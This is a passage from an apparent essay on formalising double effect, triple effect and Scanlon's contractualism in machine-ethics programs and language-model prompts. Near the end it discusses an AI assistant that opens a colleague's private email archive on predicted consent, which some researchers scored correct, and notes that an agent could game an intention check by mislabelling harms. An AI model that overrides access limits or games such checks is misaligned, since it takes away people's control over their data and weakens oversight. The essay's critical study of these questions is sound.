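Pereira and Saptawijaya admit that a constraint against impermissible acts works only if the modeller describes the case in enough detail. QUALM uses a more general test, in which an action is impermissible under double effect if the goal would not have been reached had the harm not occurred.

This is a version of the but-for test adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Before deleting the harm, QUALM uses abduction to find the assumptions that explain what actually happened, and holds them fixed. The test handles the standard bomber cases correctly. Without the civilian deaths, the war continues in the terror bomber's program but still ends in the tactical bomber's.

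If two allies carry out a joint raid and either country's killings would be enough to terrorise the enemy, the war still ends when only one country's killings are deleted. Pereira and Saptawijaya therefore treat the raid as a single joint action and delete both sets of killings at once.

Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, test QUALM on a version of Loop that takes place on a foggy day. The agent can see only part of the side track, which looks straight. With simplified names, the rules are:

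```
trolley on side track ← divert
man hit               ← trolley on side track, man there
five saved            ← track straight, trolley on side track
five saved            ← track loops, man hit, man heavy
track straight        ← foggy
track loops           ← not foggy
```

The program also contains the facts that it is foggy and a heavy man is on the side track. If the agent diverts the trolley, the man dies and the five live. When QUALM deletes the collision, the five still live, because the track counts as straight and the trolley has left the main line. The collision is therefore a side effect, and the diversion is permissible.

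Then the fog lifts, and the agent updates the program with *not foggy*. The track now loops, so the only way to save the five is for the trolley to hit someone heavy. When QUALM deletes the collision, the five die, so the same diversion, with the same victim, now fails the test.

The rules about fog describe what the agent believes, and Saptawijaya and Pereira say that they are judging from the agent's perspective. Taken literally, though, the rules mean that fog straightens railway tracks. Outside the program, the track still looped in the fog and the man's body still saved the five. It seems fair to judge the agent by its beliefs, but QUALM's program has only one set of statements for both beliefs and facts, so it can't represent an agent that believes the track is straight when it isn't.

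After the fog lifts, the agent can also defend the diversion in hindsight. It evaluates the statement "Had I known that the track loops, then if I had not diverted the trolley, the five would have been saved" and finds it false. This shows that the diversion was necessary, but not that it was permissible. Someone who shoved the man in Footbridge could truthfully make the same defence, since the five would have died without the shove.

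### Who put the man on the track?

Triple effect is supposed to permit the diversion even when the agent knows that the track loops. Pereira and Saptawijaya test this with another statement, "If the man had not been pushed, he would not have been hit." In Loop this is false, because the man was already on the track and nobody pushed him, so they conclude that triple effect permits the diversion. In Loop-Push, the side track is empty and the agent pushes a man onto it. The statement is now true, so the push is impermissible.

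These are the verdicts Kamm would want, but the test checks how the victim came to be in the way rather than what the agent is aiming at. In her Extra Push case, Kamm condemns pushing the *trolley* harder so that it hits a man who is already on the side track. The test permits this because nobody put him there.

Pereira and Saptawijaya apply only double effect to the bombers. By the reasoning they use for Loop, triple effect would have a worse result here: it would permit terror bombing, because the civilians were already living in the city and the bomber did nothing to put them there. Broadening the test to cover any extra step that the harm requires would rule out the harder push. It would still permit terror bombing, since dropping the bombs is the only step.

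The program actually distinguishes between sending a threat to a person and sending a person to a threat. Otsuka doubted that this difference could justify opposite verdicts.

### The man in the cart

Saptawijaya and Pereira then complicate the foggy example. The fog has cleared, and the agent realises that the man on the loop is too light to stop the trolley. A heavy cart stands on a bridge above the side track. The agent diverts the trolley and pushes the cart down in front of it. The agent learns only afterwards that a heavy man was inside the cart.

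They defend the push with three statements:

| Statement | QUALM's answer, as they report it | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| If the man in the cart had not been hit, the five would not have been saved. | true | His being hit was a means. |
| If he had not been pushed, he would not have been hit. | false | Pushing *him* did not cause the collision. |
| If the cart had not been pushed, he would not have been hit. | true | Pushing *the cart* caused it. |

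They conclude that his being hit was just a side effect of pushing the cart, so triple effect permits the push.

The first row contains a mistake. The printed rules make the cart itself heavy enough to stop the trolley, so if QUALM deletes only the collision with the man, the trolley still hits the cart and the five still live. The statement is therefore false, and double effect already permits the push, as in Collapse Bridge. The answer that Saptawijaya and Pereira report requires the cart to be heavy enough only because the man is inside it, which makes the case more like Drop Man.

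Even with this correction, the truth of the second statement depends on how the modeller describes the action. QUALM treats "push the cart" and "push the man" as separate actions, so it can delete the push on the man and leave the cart falling with him inside. But anyone who pushes a cart with a man in it also pushes the man. If the modeller included this, and added that he landed on the track because he was pushed, the second statement would be true and the defence would fail, even though the agent and the cart were unchanged.

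The agent didn't know the man was there, so it pushed the cart neither *in order that* he be hit nor *because* he would be hit, and Kamm's distinction doesn't apply. It made a mistake, and perhaps it should have looked inside. QUALM could have excused the agent as it did in the fog case, by running the double-effect test on what the agent believed when it acted.

Suppose instead that the agent knew about the man from the start. It sees an empty cart that is too light and another that is heavy enough only because a man is asleep inside, and it pushes the occupied one. On Kamm's view, this must be wrong, because the push is meant only to get his weight onto the track. But neither the second nor the third statement depends on when the agent found out about him, so both would keep their truth values and the argument would again permit the push. A robot that used this argument could get round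 any ban on pushing people by pushing whatever they were sitting in. ACORDA, the older system, would forbid the push, because a human body would supply the weight that stops the trolley.

### Direct and indirect killing

In *The Weak Completion Semantics and Equality*, Dietz Saldanha, Hölldobler and colleagues (2018) complain that Pereira and Saptawijaya have no general method for ethical dilemmas. Their own version of triple effect forbids intentional killing only when the death is a direct effect of the agent's action. Their program permits changing the switch in Loop, because the trolley causes the death afterwards, but forbids throwing the man down in Footbridge.

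This result depends on an odd detail of their Footbridge, in which the man dies as soon as the agent throws him down and his dead body blocks the track. If he landed alive and the trolley then killed him, as in Thomson's story, his death would be just as indirect as the workman's in Loop, and the program would have no basis for distinguishing the two cases. Directness is also a poor guide to intention, since a poisoner intends the victim's death even if it comes days after the poisoner's last action. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are hand-crafted.

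### Does a ban on harmful means include triple effect?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state that their version of double effect "subsumes" triple effect through its condition on means. They accurately describe triple effect as allowing some harms that serve as means, if the agent doesn't intend them. But that condition, F4, forbids every bad effect that is a means to a good one.

The statement is defensible if it means only that their rule is stricter, so that any action that passes it would also satisfy triple effect. But the rule doesn't give an agent the permissions that triple effect was meant to add. In Loop, their program would delete the workman and compute that the people on the main track die, so throwing the switch would fail F4.

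Removing F4 doesn't help. Pushing the man in Footbridge already passes their condition on intention, F3, and throwing the switch in Loop would pass it for the same reason. The program would have to give these verdicts:

| | With F4 | Without F4 | Kamm's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing the switch in Loop | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Pushing the man in Footbridge | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |

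Neither version matches Kamm's view. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord didn't run into this problem because they simulated only a switch case and a push case, both from a set of four that psychologists had described in detail. The next case in the set was Loop, which they cite as the kind of case triple effect was designed for.

### A sketch of a more faithful encoding

None of these programs records what the agent aims at separately from what it counts on. The following sketch shows how a hypothetical program might do so.

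The program would keep two lists. *Aims* would contain the outcomes that the agent is trying to bring about, whether as ends or as means. *Reliances* would contain the facts and side effects that the agent expects, and without which it would drop the plan. At Kamm's party, the fun is an aim and the friends' indebtedness is a reliance. One constraint would do most of the work:

```
forbidden ← aim(X), harmful(X)
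```

Here "harmful" has to be as broad as Kamm's "evil", so that it covers both the collision and the death. A harm among the reliances would not trigger the constraint, but the good would still have to be important enough to justify the harm.

An agent could evade the constraint by putting everything unpleasant on the second list, so someone would have to check the lists against its behaviour. Bratman's marks of intention suggest three experiments for Loop:

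| Situation | If the collision is an aim | If it is only a reliance |
|---|---|---|
| There is nobody on the side track. | The agent looks for someone to put there. | The agent doesn't look. |
| The trolley is going to miss the workman. | The agent pushes it harder. | The agent doesn't push it harder. |
| The agent gets a chance to free the workman. | The agent rules this out. | The agent can try to free him. |

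The experiments make sense only for an agent that searches and tries again when pursuing its other goals. A simple program that carries out one plan and stops would never show these marks, even for the survival of the five. An agent might also intend a harm opportunistically, like Liao's guest with the tray of nuts, and still pass all three experiments.

A more serious difficulty is that abduction searches for means. To save the five in Loop, QUALM works backwards from their survival to the collision, and from the collision to the switch. It finds the switch by searching for a way to make the trolley hit the man. By Bratman's first mark, the collision therefore counts as an aim, so the sketch would forbid the diversion.

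A programmer could avoid this by giving the agent a separate goal of getting the trolley off its original course. The agent would find the switch by pursuing that goal, notice that the trolley will come back, and then check whether anything will stop it. It would then only rely on the collision rather than intend it. But this is Kamm's disputed description of the case, so the program would permit the diversion only because the programmer had already accepted that description.

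A machine also has more difficulty keeping reliance separate from search when it has many options. Planning software that reasoned like the air force in Kamm's munitions example might compare a hundred plants and discard every one where no children would die. Its records could still list the deaths as something it relied on, but it would in effect be searching for places where children will die.

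## How can Scanlon's test be turned into a procedure?

A contractualist program needs to compare what each person could object to, not establish whether the passer-by in Loop aims at the collision or only relies on it. The comparison looks easier to program, since a programmer can list the people affected and put a number on what each stands to lose.

### Minimising the largest burden

The simplest procedure looks only at whoever would be worst affected. Write *bᵢ(P)* for the burden on person *i* if people generally followed principle *P*. The program rejects *P* if there is an alternative *Q* for which

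*max bᵢ(Q) < max bᵢ(P)*

In other words, someone can reject a principle if another one would make the largest burden on any single person smaller.

Suppose three people share a flat with a cleaning robot. Principle A lets the robot clean whenever the floor is dirty, while principle B lets it clean only in the afternoon. Ana is a light sleeper, so she suffers when it cleans at night. Ben and Cem work at home in the afternoon. On a scale from 0 to 10, their burdens might be:

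| | Ana | Ben | Cem | Largest burden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle A | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Principle B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

The formula rejects A because B reduces the largest burden from 7 to 4. A program that minimised the total would choose A.

Like Scanlon's test, the formula doesn't add Ben's and Cem's complaints together, but it is much cruder. If B imposed burdens of 6.9 on both Ben and Cem, the formula would still rule out A, although B would then burden two people almost as heavily as A burdens Ana. Scanlon would ask whether Ana's reasons for rejecting A are sufficient given Ben's and Cem's reasons for rejecting B, and a difference of 0.1 seems unlikely to settle that.

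The formula also leaves out how a burden arises, such as whether someone could have avoided it by not making a promise. Burdens unrelated to the choice can also distort the result. If Cem has a bad back and the modeller scores his pain as 8 under both principles, the largest burden is 8 either way, and Ana's sleep no longer affects the result. So the modeller should count only what the principles change.

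Parfit's organ case shows how much the formula's result depends on the numbers entered. Suppose Grey would lose five years of life by giving up an organ, and White would lose twenty without it. If the modeller enters only those figures, any principle that lets Grey keep the organ fails the test. Scanlon's reply to Parfit depends on how insecure people would feel if others could claim their organs. Estimating that insecurity is the hard part of the test, and someone has to do it before the formula is of any use.

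### Principles with exceptions

Saptawijaya and Pereira start from a different part of Scanlon's theory and leave out burdens. In *The Potential of Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality*, they describe morality as a possibly defeasible "argumentative consensus". On their reading, an action that breaks a general principle is impermissible unless some further consideration justifies an exception. This suits logic programming, where a new fact or rule can overturn an earlier conclusion.

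One of their illustrations is a court case. Han, Saptawijaya and Moniz Pereira (2012), in *Moral reasoning under uncertainty*, had modelled a jury that must decide whether a man called Ian intentionally shoved someone off a footbridge. Nobody saw the shove. The jury knows only that the man died on the track and that Ian was on the bridge. If Ian was running in a hurry, or the bridge was slippery, he may have bumped into the man by accident. The program convicts if the probability of an intentional shove is above 0.95, its standard for proof beyond reasonable doubt, and acquits if the probability is below 0.6:

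| What the jury learns | Probability that the shove was intentional | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge was dry and Ian wasn't running. | 0.97 | guilty |
| The bridge was dry. | about 0.8 | none |
| The bridge was slippery. | 0.29 | not guilty |
| The bridge was slippery and Ian was running. | 0.05 | not guilty |

In the second row, the program waits for more evidence. A real criminal court would acquit Ian because the prosecution had not proved its case.

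Saptawijaya and Pereira present this as contractualist argument because the jurors share a standard, and each new piece of evidence can justify an exception to the previous verdict. But the jurors argue about what happened, not about which principles people could reject. The principle they apply is double effect, which Scanlon doesn't accept, and the program contains no argument for accepting it. Saptawijaya and Pereira treat the foggy version of Loop similarly. Once the fog has lifted, they offer triple effect as the exception that justifies diverting the trolley. A contractualist would first have to ask whether the workman could reasonably reject that exception.

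Their other illustration is a robot that has to rescue a princess. Lopes and Pereira built the original version in *Prospective Storytelling Agents*. The robot must get past one of two guards to reach the castle. If its moral rules conflict, it chooses the plan that breaks the fewest of them and achieves the most goals. When both guards are human, it therefore kills one of them to save the princess, despite a rule against killing humans.

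In the later version, the guards are a giant spider and a human ninja. The robot has a survival score of 0.4 against the spider and 0.7 against the ninja, and it needs more than 0.6 to expect to survive. The story has four episodes:

1. With no moral rule in force, the robot has no intention of saving the princess.
2. It adopts a rule, which the researchers call utilitarian, of saving her only if it can expect to survive. It fights the ninja.
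3. The princess objects to killing a human. The robot can't satisfy both her rule and its own, so it gives up.
4. The princess adds a rule that the robot must save her at any cost. It fights the spider and loses.

Saptawijaya and Pereira see a form of Scanlon's deliberation in this exchange of rules and objections. The exchange resembles his view in that principles have exceptions and someone can ask for a justification. However, the princess wins the argument by changing the robot's rules, not by showing that her objection is stronger than anyone else's. The ninja has the most to lose, but he is protected only because she speaks up for him. If she had preferred the robot to kill him, the same program would have followed her preference.

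### One argument for each person and reason

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues build their framework around comparing objections. They use ASPIC+, an existing system for constructing arguments from premises and rules and working out which arguments defeat which. Its premises can be undisputed facts or claims open to challenge. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues recommend treating all non-moral information as undisputed, so that only moral reasons can be challenged.

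The program evaluates one action at a time. For each affected person, it first assigns a weight to each value at stake, such as privacy or wellbeing. The weight measures how strongly the action promotes or violates that value from the person's point of view. The program then discards any reason whose weight falls below the person's threshold for that value. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues adapted this filter from work by Adam Wyner and Tomasz Zurek, whose version discards a claim if it fails on any one value. The new version checks each value separately, so a person can object on grounds of privacy even if the action doesn't affect their autonomy enough to matter.

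The program then turns each remaining reason into a separate argument that the agent should act or that it shouldn't. Each argument must rest on one person's reason, and the undisputed facts determine whether that person is entitled to raise it. For example, if an action would physically injure one person, another person can't object solely because of that injury, however much they care about it.

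Arguments with opposite conclusions attack each other. An argument defeats one it attacks unless it has less weight. The program accepts an argument if nothing defeats it, or if other accepted arguments defeat everything that does. It doesn't add weights together, so two weak arguments can't defeat a strong one.

Wyner and Zurek's approach would give each person a separate set of arguments and accept only those that survive in every set. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues find this too cautious for moral decisions. If a self-driving car must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and scratch its paint, the car's owner has some reason to object to swerving, so the program might support neither option. If all the arguments are in a single set, the pedestrian's argument clearly defeats the owner's.

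### The secret cigarette

In their worked example, the home assistant must decide whether to tell the smoker's partner about the secret cigarette. The threshold is 2 for everyone, and the weights are:

| | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The partner's privacy reason falls below the threshold, so the program discards it. With simplified names, the main rules are:

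```
privacy concern(X) ← owns information(X), not receiver(X)
do not disclose    ← privacy concern(X), privacy reason(X)
disclose           ← receiver(X), autonomy reason(X)
```

A further rule cancels the privacy objection if the owner of the information has consented to its disclosure. The smoker owns the information, would not receive it and hasn't consented, so the program builds an argument of weight 3 against disclosure. The partner would receive the information and could use it to make better-informed choices, so the program also builds an argument of weight 2 for disclosure. The smoker's autonomy reason passes the filter but produces no argument, because the third rule applies only to the receiver. The assistant keeps the secret because the privacy argument has the greater weight.

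Small changes to the example show how the framework behaves:

| Change | For disclosing | Against disclosing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | Keep the secret |
| The partner's autonomy matters more. | 3 | 3 | No verdict |
| Ten people would each benefit from knowing. | ten arguments of 2 | 3 | Keep the secret |
| The partner exaggerates. | 4, but really 2 | 3 | Disclose |

In the tie, neither argument is weaker, so each defeats the other and the program accepts neither. The assistant must still act, and if it stays silent whenever it has no verdict, every tie is resolved in the smoker's favour, although nothing in the framework favours the smoker. Scanlon's test does seem to give an answer here, which is that both disclosure and silence are permissible because neither principle faces a stronger objection than the other.

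With ten people, the smoker's argument defeats all ten opposing arguments one at a time, and it would defeat a thousand in the same way. This follows Scanlon's restriction to individual objections, although he now gives numbers a larger role than the framework does. If all ten had a weight of 3, the result would be the same deadlock as with one. The program would also deadlock in Bystander and Footbridge if everyone gave their own life the same weight. To forbid only the shove, a modeller would have to add a weightier reason, such as control over one's own body.

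Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate the result by changing their weights. The partner gains by claiming 4, and the smoker can respond in the same way. If the scale stops at 5, both have an incentive to claim 5, so every dispute between people who understand the system ends in a tie.

They concede other limits. The program gives a single verdict without letting people answer one another and revise their positions. It doesn't account for how the effects of several actions add up, so an assistant that reveals one harmless detail every day could eventually reveal a great deal. It can't identify values its designers left out. Reasoning in ASPIC+ can also be computationally hard, and the researchers haven't yet analysed how hard it is in their framework. They suggest that a language model could pick out the relevant arguments from a description of the situation.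 This would save work, but the model's selection would determine which objections the program takes into account.

### Can personal weights replace generic reasons?

The most important gap they acknowledge is that they link the ordering of weights only informally to what people can reasonably reject. A weight of 3 may mean the smoker cares a lot about the secret, but it doesn't follow that the smoker has a strong claim to keep it.

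Marcos-Vidal and colleagues try to satisfy Scanlon's restriction to generic reasons by using broad values that anyone could appeal to. But each person sets their own weights for these values, so a weight can still reflect a personal reason. The man who detests his neighbour's Chopin can't object to the composer, but he can claim to need quiet, which is a generic reason, and give it a weight of 5 because he dislikes the music.

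Personal weights cause the opposite problem for people who undervalue their own interests. Someone who gives their own privacy a weight of 1 has no privacy objection if the threshold is 2. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues think this fits contractualism, because they hold that people can't reasonably reject a principle on grounds outside their own values. But Scanlon's test depends on what people *could* reasonably reject, partly to protect those too meek to object. Inferring the weights from behaviour wouldn't solve this. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preferences mix people's values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. For example, a person may guard a secret fiercely only because a controlling partner has made them ashamed of it.

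A better approach would be to attach weights to positions. The designers would decide how strongly anyone can object when a household device reveals their private habits to a partner, and give that weight to everyone in that position. Circumstances could still matter. If the partner has severe asthma and the smoker smoked in their bedroom, the partner is in a different position from someone who is merely curious. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that designers would usually assign the weights, or that the system would infer them from context. Weighting positions would make exaggeration harder, but the designers would be making the moral judgement that the framework was supposed to help with.

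Even with better weights, the program would still compare reasons for and against one disclosure, whereas Scanlon compares principles. A principle that let assistants reveal secrets whenever the listener had a strong enough interest would affect everyone who lives with such a device, including people with nothing to hide at the moment. They might stop talking freely at home. None of these people appear in the cigarette example. The program also doesn't evaluate narrower principles, such as one that lets the assistant urge the smoker to confess.

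### An earlier contractualist robot

One of the people behind this framework had already worked on a simpler robot, a simulated cleaner called Sweepy. *Modelling Moral Decision-Making in a Contractualist Artificial Agent* (Dalmasso, Marcos-Vidal and Pretus, 2025) describes how Sweepy combines norms that its designers wrote in advance with feedback from users. The paper counts an action as appropriate if the norms governing a relationship between two agents justify it. In simulations, Sweepy learned to adapt to individual users in different scenarios.

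The robot is part of a broader project. In *Moral agents as relational systems*, Vidal, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) object that utilitarian algorithms don't account for how benefits and burdens are distributed as long as the majority benefits. Their "Contract-Based" model uses human feedback to create new norms and to change how much a norm matters in a particular group or kind of relationship. For instance, behaviour that is rude between strangers might be normal between siblings.

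Learning which norms people actually live by is useful, since reasonable objections often depend on what people have come to expect. But an action can satisfy the user without being justifiable to everyone it affects. Suppose Sweepy's owner praises it for vacuuming at midnight. The praise gives it a reason to do so again, but the neighbour downstairs, who can't sleep, has no way to rate it. Even a neighbour who could rate it might approve too readily or complain about everything. *Does Contractualism Shape Trust and Perceived Agency in Social Robots?* found that people perceive contractualist agents as more reliable, but a robot that its users like can still treat other people badly.

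Marcos-Vidal and colleagues consider their 2026 framework more flexible than Sweepy because it uses values instead of norms, and more faithful to Scanlon because it represents people's objections as arguments. The second claim seems right, but Sweepy has the advantage that people can correct it after seeing what it does.

### Approximating an agreement

Resource-rational contractualism is an attempt to decide how much effort a moral decision deserves. The ideal is the agreement that everyone affected would reach if they were rational and fully informed and had unlimited time. An agent can rarely work out what that agreement would be, so it uses a method that takes less effort and should come close. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, develops the idea as a theory of how people make moral judgements, and *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*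 applies it to machines.

The methods differ in how the agent reaches an agreement and in what the agreement covers:

| What people agree on | Real negotiation | Simulated negotiation | Result of an earlier agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single case | A citizens' assembly discusses one issue. | The agent imagines what those affected would agree to. | The agent follows a precedent. |
| How much weight each person's welfare gets | Health bodies negotiate how to share limited resources. | The agent works out how much an action would seem to value each person. | The agent applies fixed weights. |
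| A rule | A legislature debates a law. | The agent imagines everyone following the rule. | The agent applies a familiar rule. |

*Virtual bargaining* means imagining what those affected would agree to in a particular case. Even an agent that usually follows rules can use it to see when a rule has stopped serving its purpose. For example, a sign that reads "emergency vehicles only" should probably not keep out an ordinary car bringing a doctor to an accident, but it probably should keep out an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend.

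The proposal gives a formula for the ideal agreement, borrowed from the mathematician John Nash. Write *Δuᵢ(x)* for how much person *i* gains from arrangement *x*, compared with having no agreement. The best arrangement has the largest product of everyone's gains:

*Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x)*

If one arrangement gives two people gains of 8 and 1, the product is 8. Another that gives them 4 and 3 has a product of 12, so it is better, although the total gain is smaller. The agent then chooses the method with the highest expected product after subtracting the burden of using it, including computing time and the trouble of asking people.

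Here is a made-up example. In a routine case, applying a rule leads to an expected product of 10, simulated bargaining 12 and real consultation 13. The three methods cost 1, 5 and 20. If the stakes rise so that the products are ten or a hundred times larger, but the costs stay the same, the best method changes:

| Method | Routine case | Products 10 times larger | Products 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
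| Apply a rule | **10 − 1 = 9** | 100 − 1 = 99 | 1,000 − 1 = 999 |
| Simulate a bargain | 12 − 5 = 7 | **120 − 5 = 115** | 1,200 − 5 = 1,195 |
| Ask the people affected | 13 − 20 = −7 | 130 − 20 = 110 | **1,300 − 20 = 1,280** |

This is a sensible way to think about effort, but the formula is awkward to apply. The agent has to estimate how good each method's answer will be before using the method. The size of the product also depends on the number of people and the units of utility, so it is unclear how to subtract the cost of computing from it. The proposal offers the formula as only one way to make the idea precise.

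The theory of human judgement has its own critics. Kardos, in *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, argues that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which moral process people use. If so, a machine that chose its methods purely by how much computation they need would not be copying human judgement, though it might still be well designed. Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Contractualist moral cognition needs a legalese-of-thought*, point out that the theory needs a formal account of how the mind represents a contract, and suggest using small programs that can handle probabilities. An artificial agent needs something similar, because if it concludes that a colleague would let it open an email, it must also know whether the agreement covers the attachments.

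A larger difference from Scanlon is that Nash's formula describes a bargain that benefits everyone, so it makes little sense when someone has to lose. If two people lose 3 and 4, the product of their "gains" is 12, the same as if they had gained 3 and 4. Excluding arrangements with losers avoids this absurdity, but it rules out turning the trolley in Bystander once everyone knows which track they are on. It would also forbid the promise-breaker to stop for an injured cyclist, because stopping leaves her neighbour worse off, whereas Scanlon's test can permit it. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* acknowledges that it assumes mutual benefit as the goal, and lists as an alternative the solution that nobody could reasonably reject. Its methods for saving effort could serve either goal.

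### Tests on language models

To test the idea, the researchers gave moral cases to four language models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They developed their prompts on 130 stories about Hank, whose neighbour is away and can't be reached. A rich stranger offers Hank money to do something to the neighbour's property. In an easy case, the stranger offers Hank ten cents to pour concrete down the neighbour's drains. In a hard one, he offers $1 million to replace one of the neighbour's flowers with a plastic one.

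The main test used 240 cases about AI agents, half of them easy. In one hard case, an AI assistant works for a project manager, David. A launch is at risk because the assistant needs an old work email from the private archive of David's colleague Chloe, who is travelling and unreachable. A successful launch would bring the team $1.2 million in bonuses and two years of job security, including for Chloe. The assistant's general rule is not to search a colleague's private archive.

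The researchers prompted the models in four ways:

- **Minimal:** give a yes-or-no answer.
- **Rules:** find the obvious rules and apply them.
- **Virtual bargaining:** simulate a negotiation among everyone affected.
- **Resource-rational:** use rules if the case is ordinary or the stakes are low, and otherwise simulate a negotiation.

All four approaches were nearly perfect on the easy cases. On the hard ones, following rules worked badly, while virtual bargaining was still nearly perfect but produced the most text. The resource-rational prompt fell between them in both accuracy and length, and seemed to help the smallest model, o4-mini, the most. In Chloe's case, DeepSeek R1 left the email unopened when it followed rules and opened it when it simulated a negotiation. The researchers counted opening it as correct.

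These results show that a short prompt can make a model use more or less effort. They provide little evidence about whether the answers are right, because the researchers set the correct answers according to mutual benefit. The correct answer was to break the rule in every hard case and keep it in every easy one. Hard cases combined small harms with large benefits, and easy cases combined large harms with small benefits, so a model that only added up gains and losses would probably have done very well too. The test therefore can't distinguish contractualist from utilitarian reasoning.

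The bargaining prompt also included instructions to treat whatever the bargainers agreed on as the moral answer, to ignore prior assumptions about rights, and to assume that the decision wouldn't necessarily set a precedent. The last instruction removes much of what Scanlon cares about. Chloe might well agree to let the assistant open this email once. She could still object to a principle that lets assistants search private archives whenever they predict that the owner wouldn't mind, because she would have to wonder what they might open next.

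A prompt can stay closer to Scanlon's wording. *OMIT the Action* (2026), which concerns bias towards inaction in language models, tells a model to look for the action that it could justify to every affected party on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. It also tells the model not to presume in favour of the agent or appeal directly to total utility. But the instruction still applies the test to actions rather than principles, and the model must decide which objections are reasonable.

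### Can a simulated objection stand for a real one?

Simulation suits Scanlon's theory well in one respect. The test concerns what people could reasonably reject, so an agent could in principle identify the relevant objections without asking anyone. Asking people may even mislead the agent if they are intimidated or poorly informed.

People know things about their own lives that a simulation leaves out. The story stipulates that Chloe's email is harmless and that she would feel only momentary surprise, but a real assistant would have to guess both. Her archive might contain a message from her doctor or an application for another job, and she might not care whether the project continues. The experiments compared the models' answers only with the researchers' own labels. The researchers didn't ask people in Chloe's position what they would accept, so the experiments provide no evidence that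 the simulated Chloe resembles a real one.

People can also object to not being asked. They have reason to want control over who reads their letters, even if they would usually say yes. An agent that replaces their permission with a prediction takes that control away, however accurate the prediction is. Scanlon's theory can explain this, since people could reasonably reject a principle that let others act on predicted consent when it would be easy to ask. The objection is weaker in an emergency. A doctor may operate on an unconscious patient who would presumably want to live, but a bonus for David's team is a much less convincing reason for not asking.

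A simulated bargain can also include terms that nobody carries out. Hank's neighbour would probably accept a plastic flower in return for a share of the $1 million, but nothing in the story requires Hank to share it. If he keeps everything, he has relied on an agreement that the neighbour would have made only for a share of the money.

The proposal's own example of a New Year's Eve party is less troubling, because the neighbours have actually agreed to it and the AI system only has to report their consent. A town bans loud noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbours have accepted a late party. A system that knows this could tell the police, who might then make an exception.

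When real consent isn't available, simulation seems more useful for finding objections than for dismissing them. Under the proposal, several AI systems would debate, each representing a different person, and a human committee would accept or reject the outcome. The debate could reveal a concern that one system missed, though the committee might not include anyone like Chloe. David's assistant also has a conflict of interest, because it would be simulating her objections while working for someone who benefits if she has none. It could at least ask David whether anyone else has a copy of the email, and try harder to reach Chloe before opening the archive.

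## How do the theories treat risk and large numbers of people?

Real agents have to act on probabilities, and many copies of one program may make the same choice at the same time. Trolley cases leave out both, because every outcome is certain and the choice arises only once.

In a made-up case, a program runs a city's water supply and can add a mineral that will slightly strengthen the teeth of all one million residents. The mineral also gives each resident an independent one-in-a-million risk of a fatal reaction. The expected number of deaths is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1, but the chance that everyone survives is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one death is about 63%.

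### Is a possible death an effect?

Double effect is about the harms an agent foresees. The program can foresee that someone will probably die, but hardly anyone would say that it foresees the death of any particular resident.

A programmer might tell the program to ignore unlikely harms. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) discusses such thresholds for moral rules. Forbidding an action because it has *any* chance of breaking a rule would be too restrictive, but there is no agreed limit. If the limit rises with the benefits, the rule may turn into an elaborate form of utilitarianism. The result can also depend on how the program groups the risks. In the water case, a program that ignores probabilities below 1% can ignore the risk to each resident, one at a time, and conclude that the mineral harms nobody. If it considers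 the whole city at once, it has to count a 63% chance of a death.

The lottery paradox is a similar puzzle. Someone can reasonably believe of each ticket in a large lottery that it will lose, but not that they will all lose. *Strength Factors* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) responds by giving beliefs five strengths, from "acceptable" to "certain", so that an agent can hold two conflicting beliefs at different strengths. In a lottery, the agent is certain that some ticket will win, and this corrects the inference that they will all lose. The water program has no such certainty that someone will die. Under the paper's rules, a conclusion is as strong as its weakest premise, so a program that believes beyond reasonable doubt that each resident will survive can infer, just as strongly, that everyone will, even though the probability of that is only 37%. The system, which the paper describes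 as a work in progress, would need a different rule for combining many small risks.

It seems better to treat the *risk* of death as the foreseen effect, however small it is. Adding the mineral then easily meets the conditions on intention and means, because a death would not help protect anyone's teeth. A low probability doesn't excuse an intended harm, though. If the managers added the mineral hoping to cause a fatal reaction they could study, the risk would be the same, but they would fail the intention condition.

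The proportionality condition can account for probability by using expected values. Suppose that stronger teeth are worth 2 to each resident, on a scale where a death is worth −1,000,000. The total benefit is 2,000,000 and the expected harm is 1,000,000, so the policy passes. But the figures would be the same if the mineral were certain to kill one known resident, Rosa, and nobody else. Her death would still be a side effect, so this version of double effect would let the program kill her to give everyone else slightly better teeth. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to limit how far small benefits can add up, and the doctrine doesn't supply a limit.

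Walzer's demand that agents reduce the harm they cause helps in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether an agent has minimised a harm depends on its circumstances and available options. If a cheap test could find the residents at risk and the city could send them bottled water, adding the mineral without testing anyone would be wrong. If no such test exists, the demand may not require any change to the policy.

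Triple effect changes nothing here, because the expected death isn't a reason for adding the mineral. It might matter if a death were useful. Suppose the dose will gradually rise to a dangerous level unless an early death prompts an inspection, and the managers go ahead because they expect such a death. Kamm could say that they rely on the death without aiming at it. But there is a 37% chance that nobody will die and the dose will keep rising. The managers therefore have a reason to make a death more likely, and acting on that reason would be like adding the extra push in her trolley case.

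### Prospects or outcomes?

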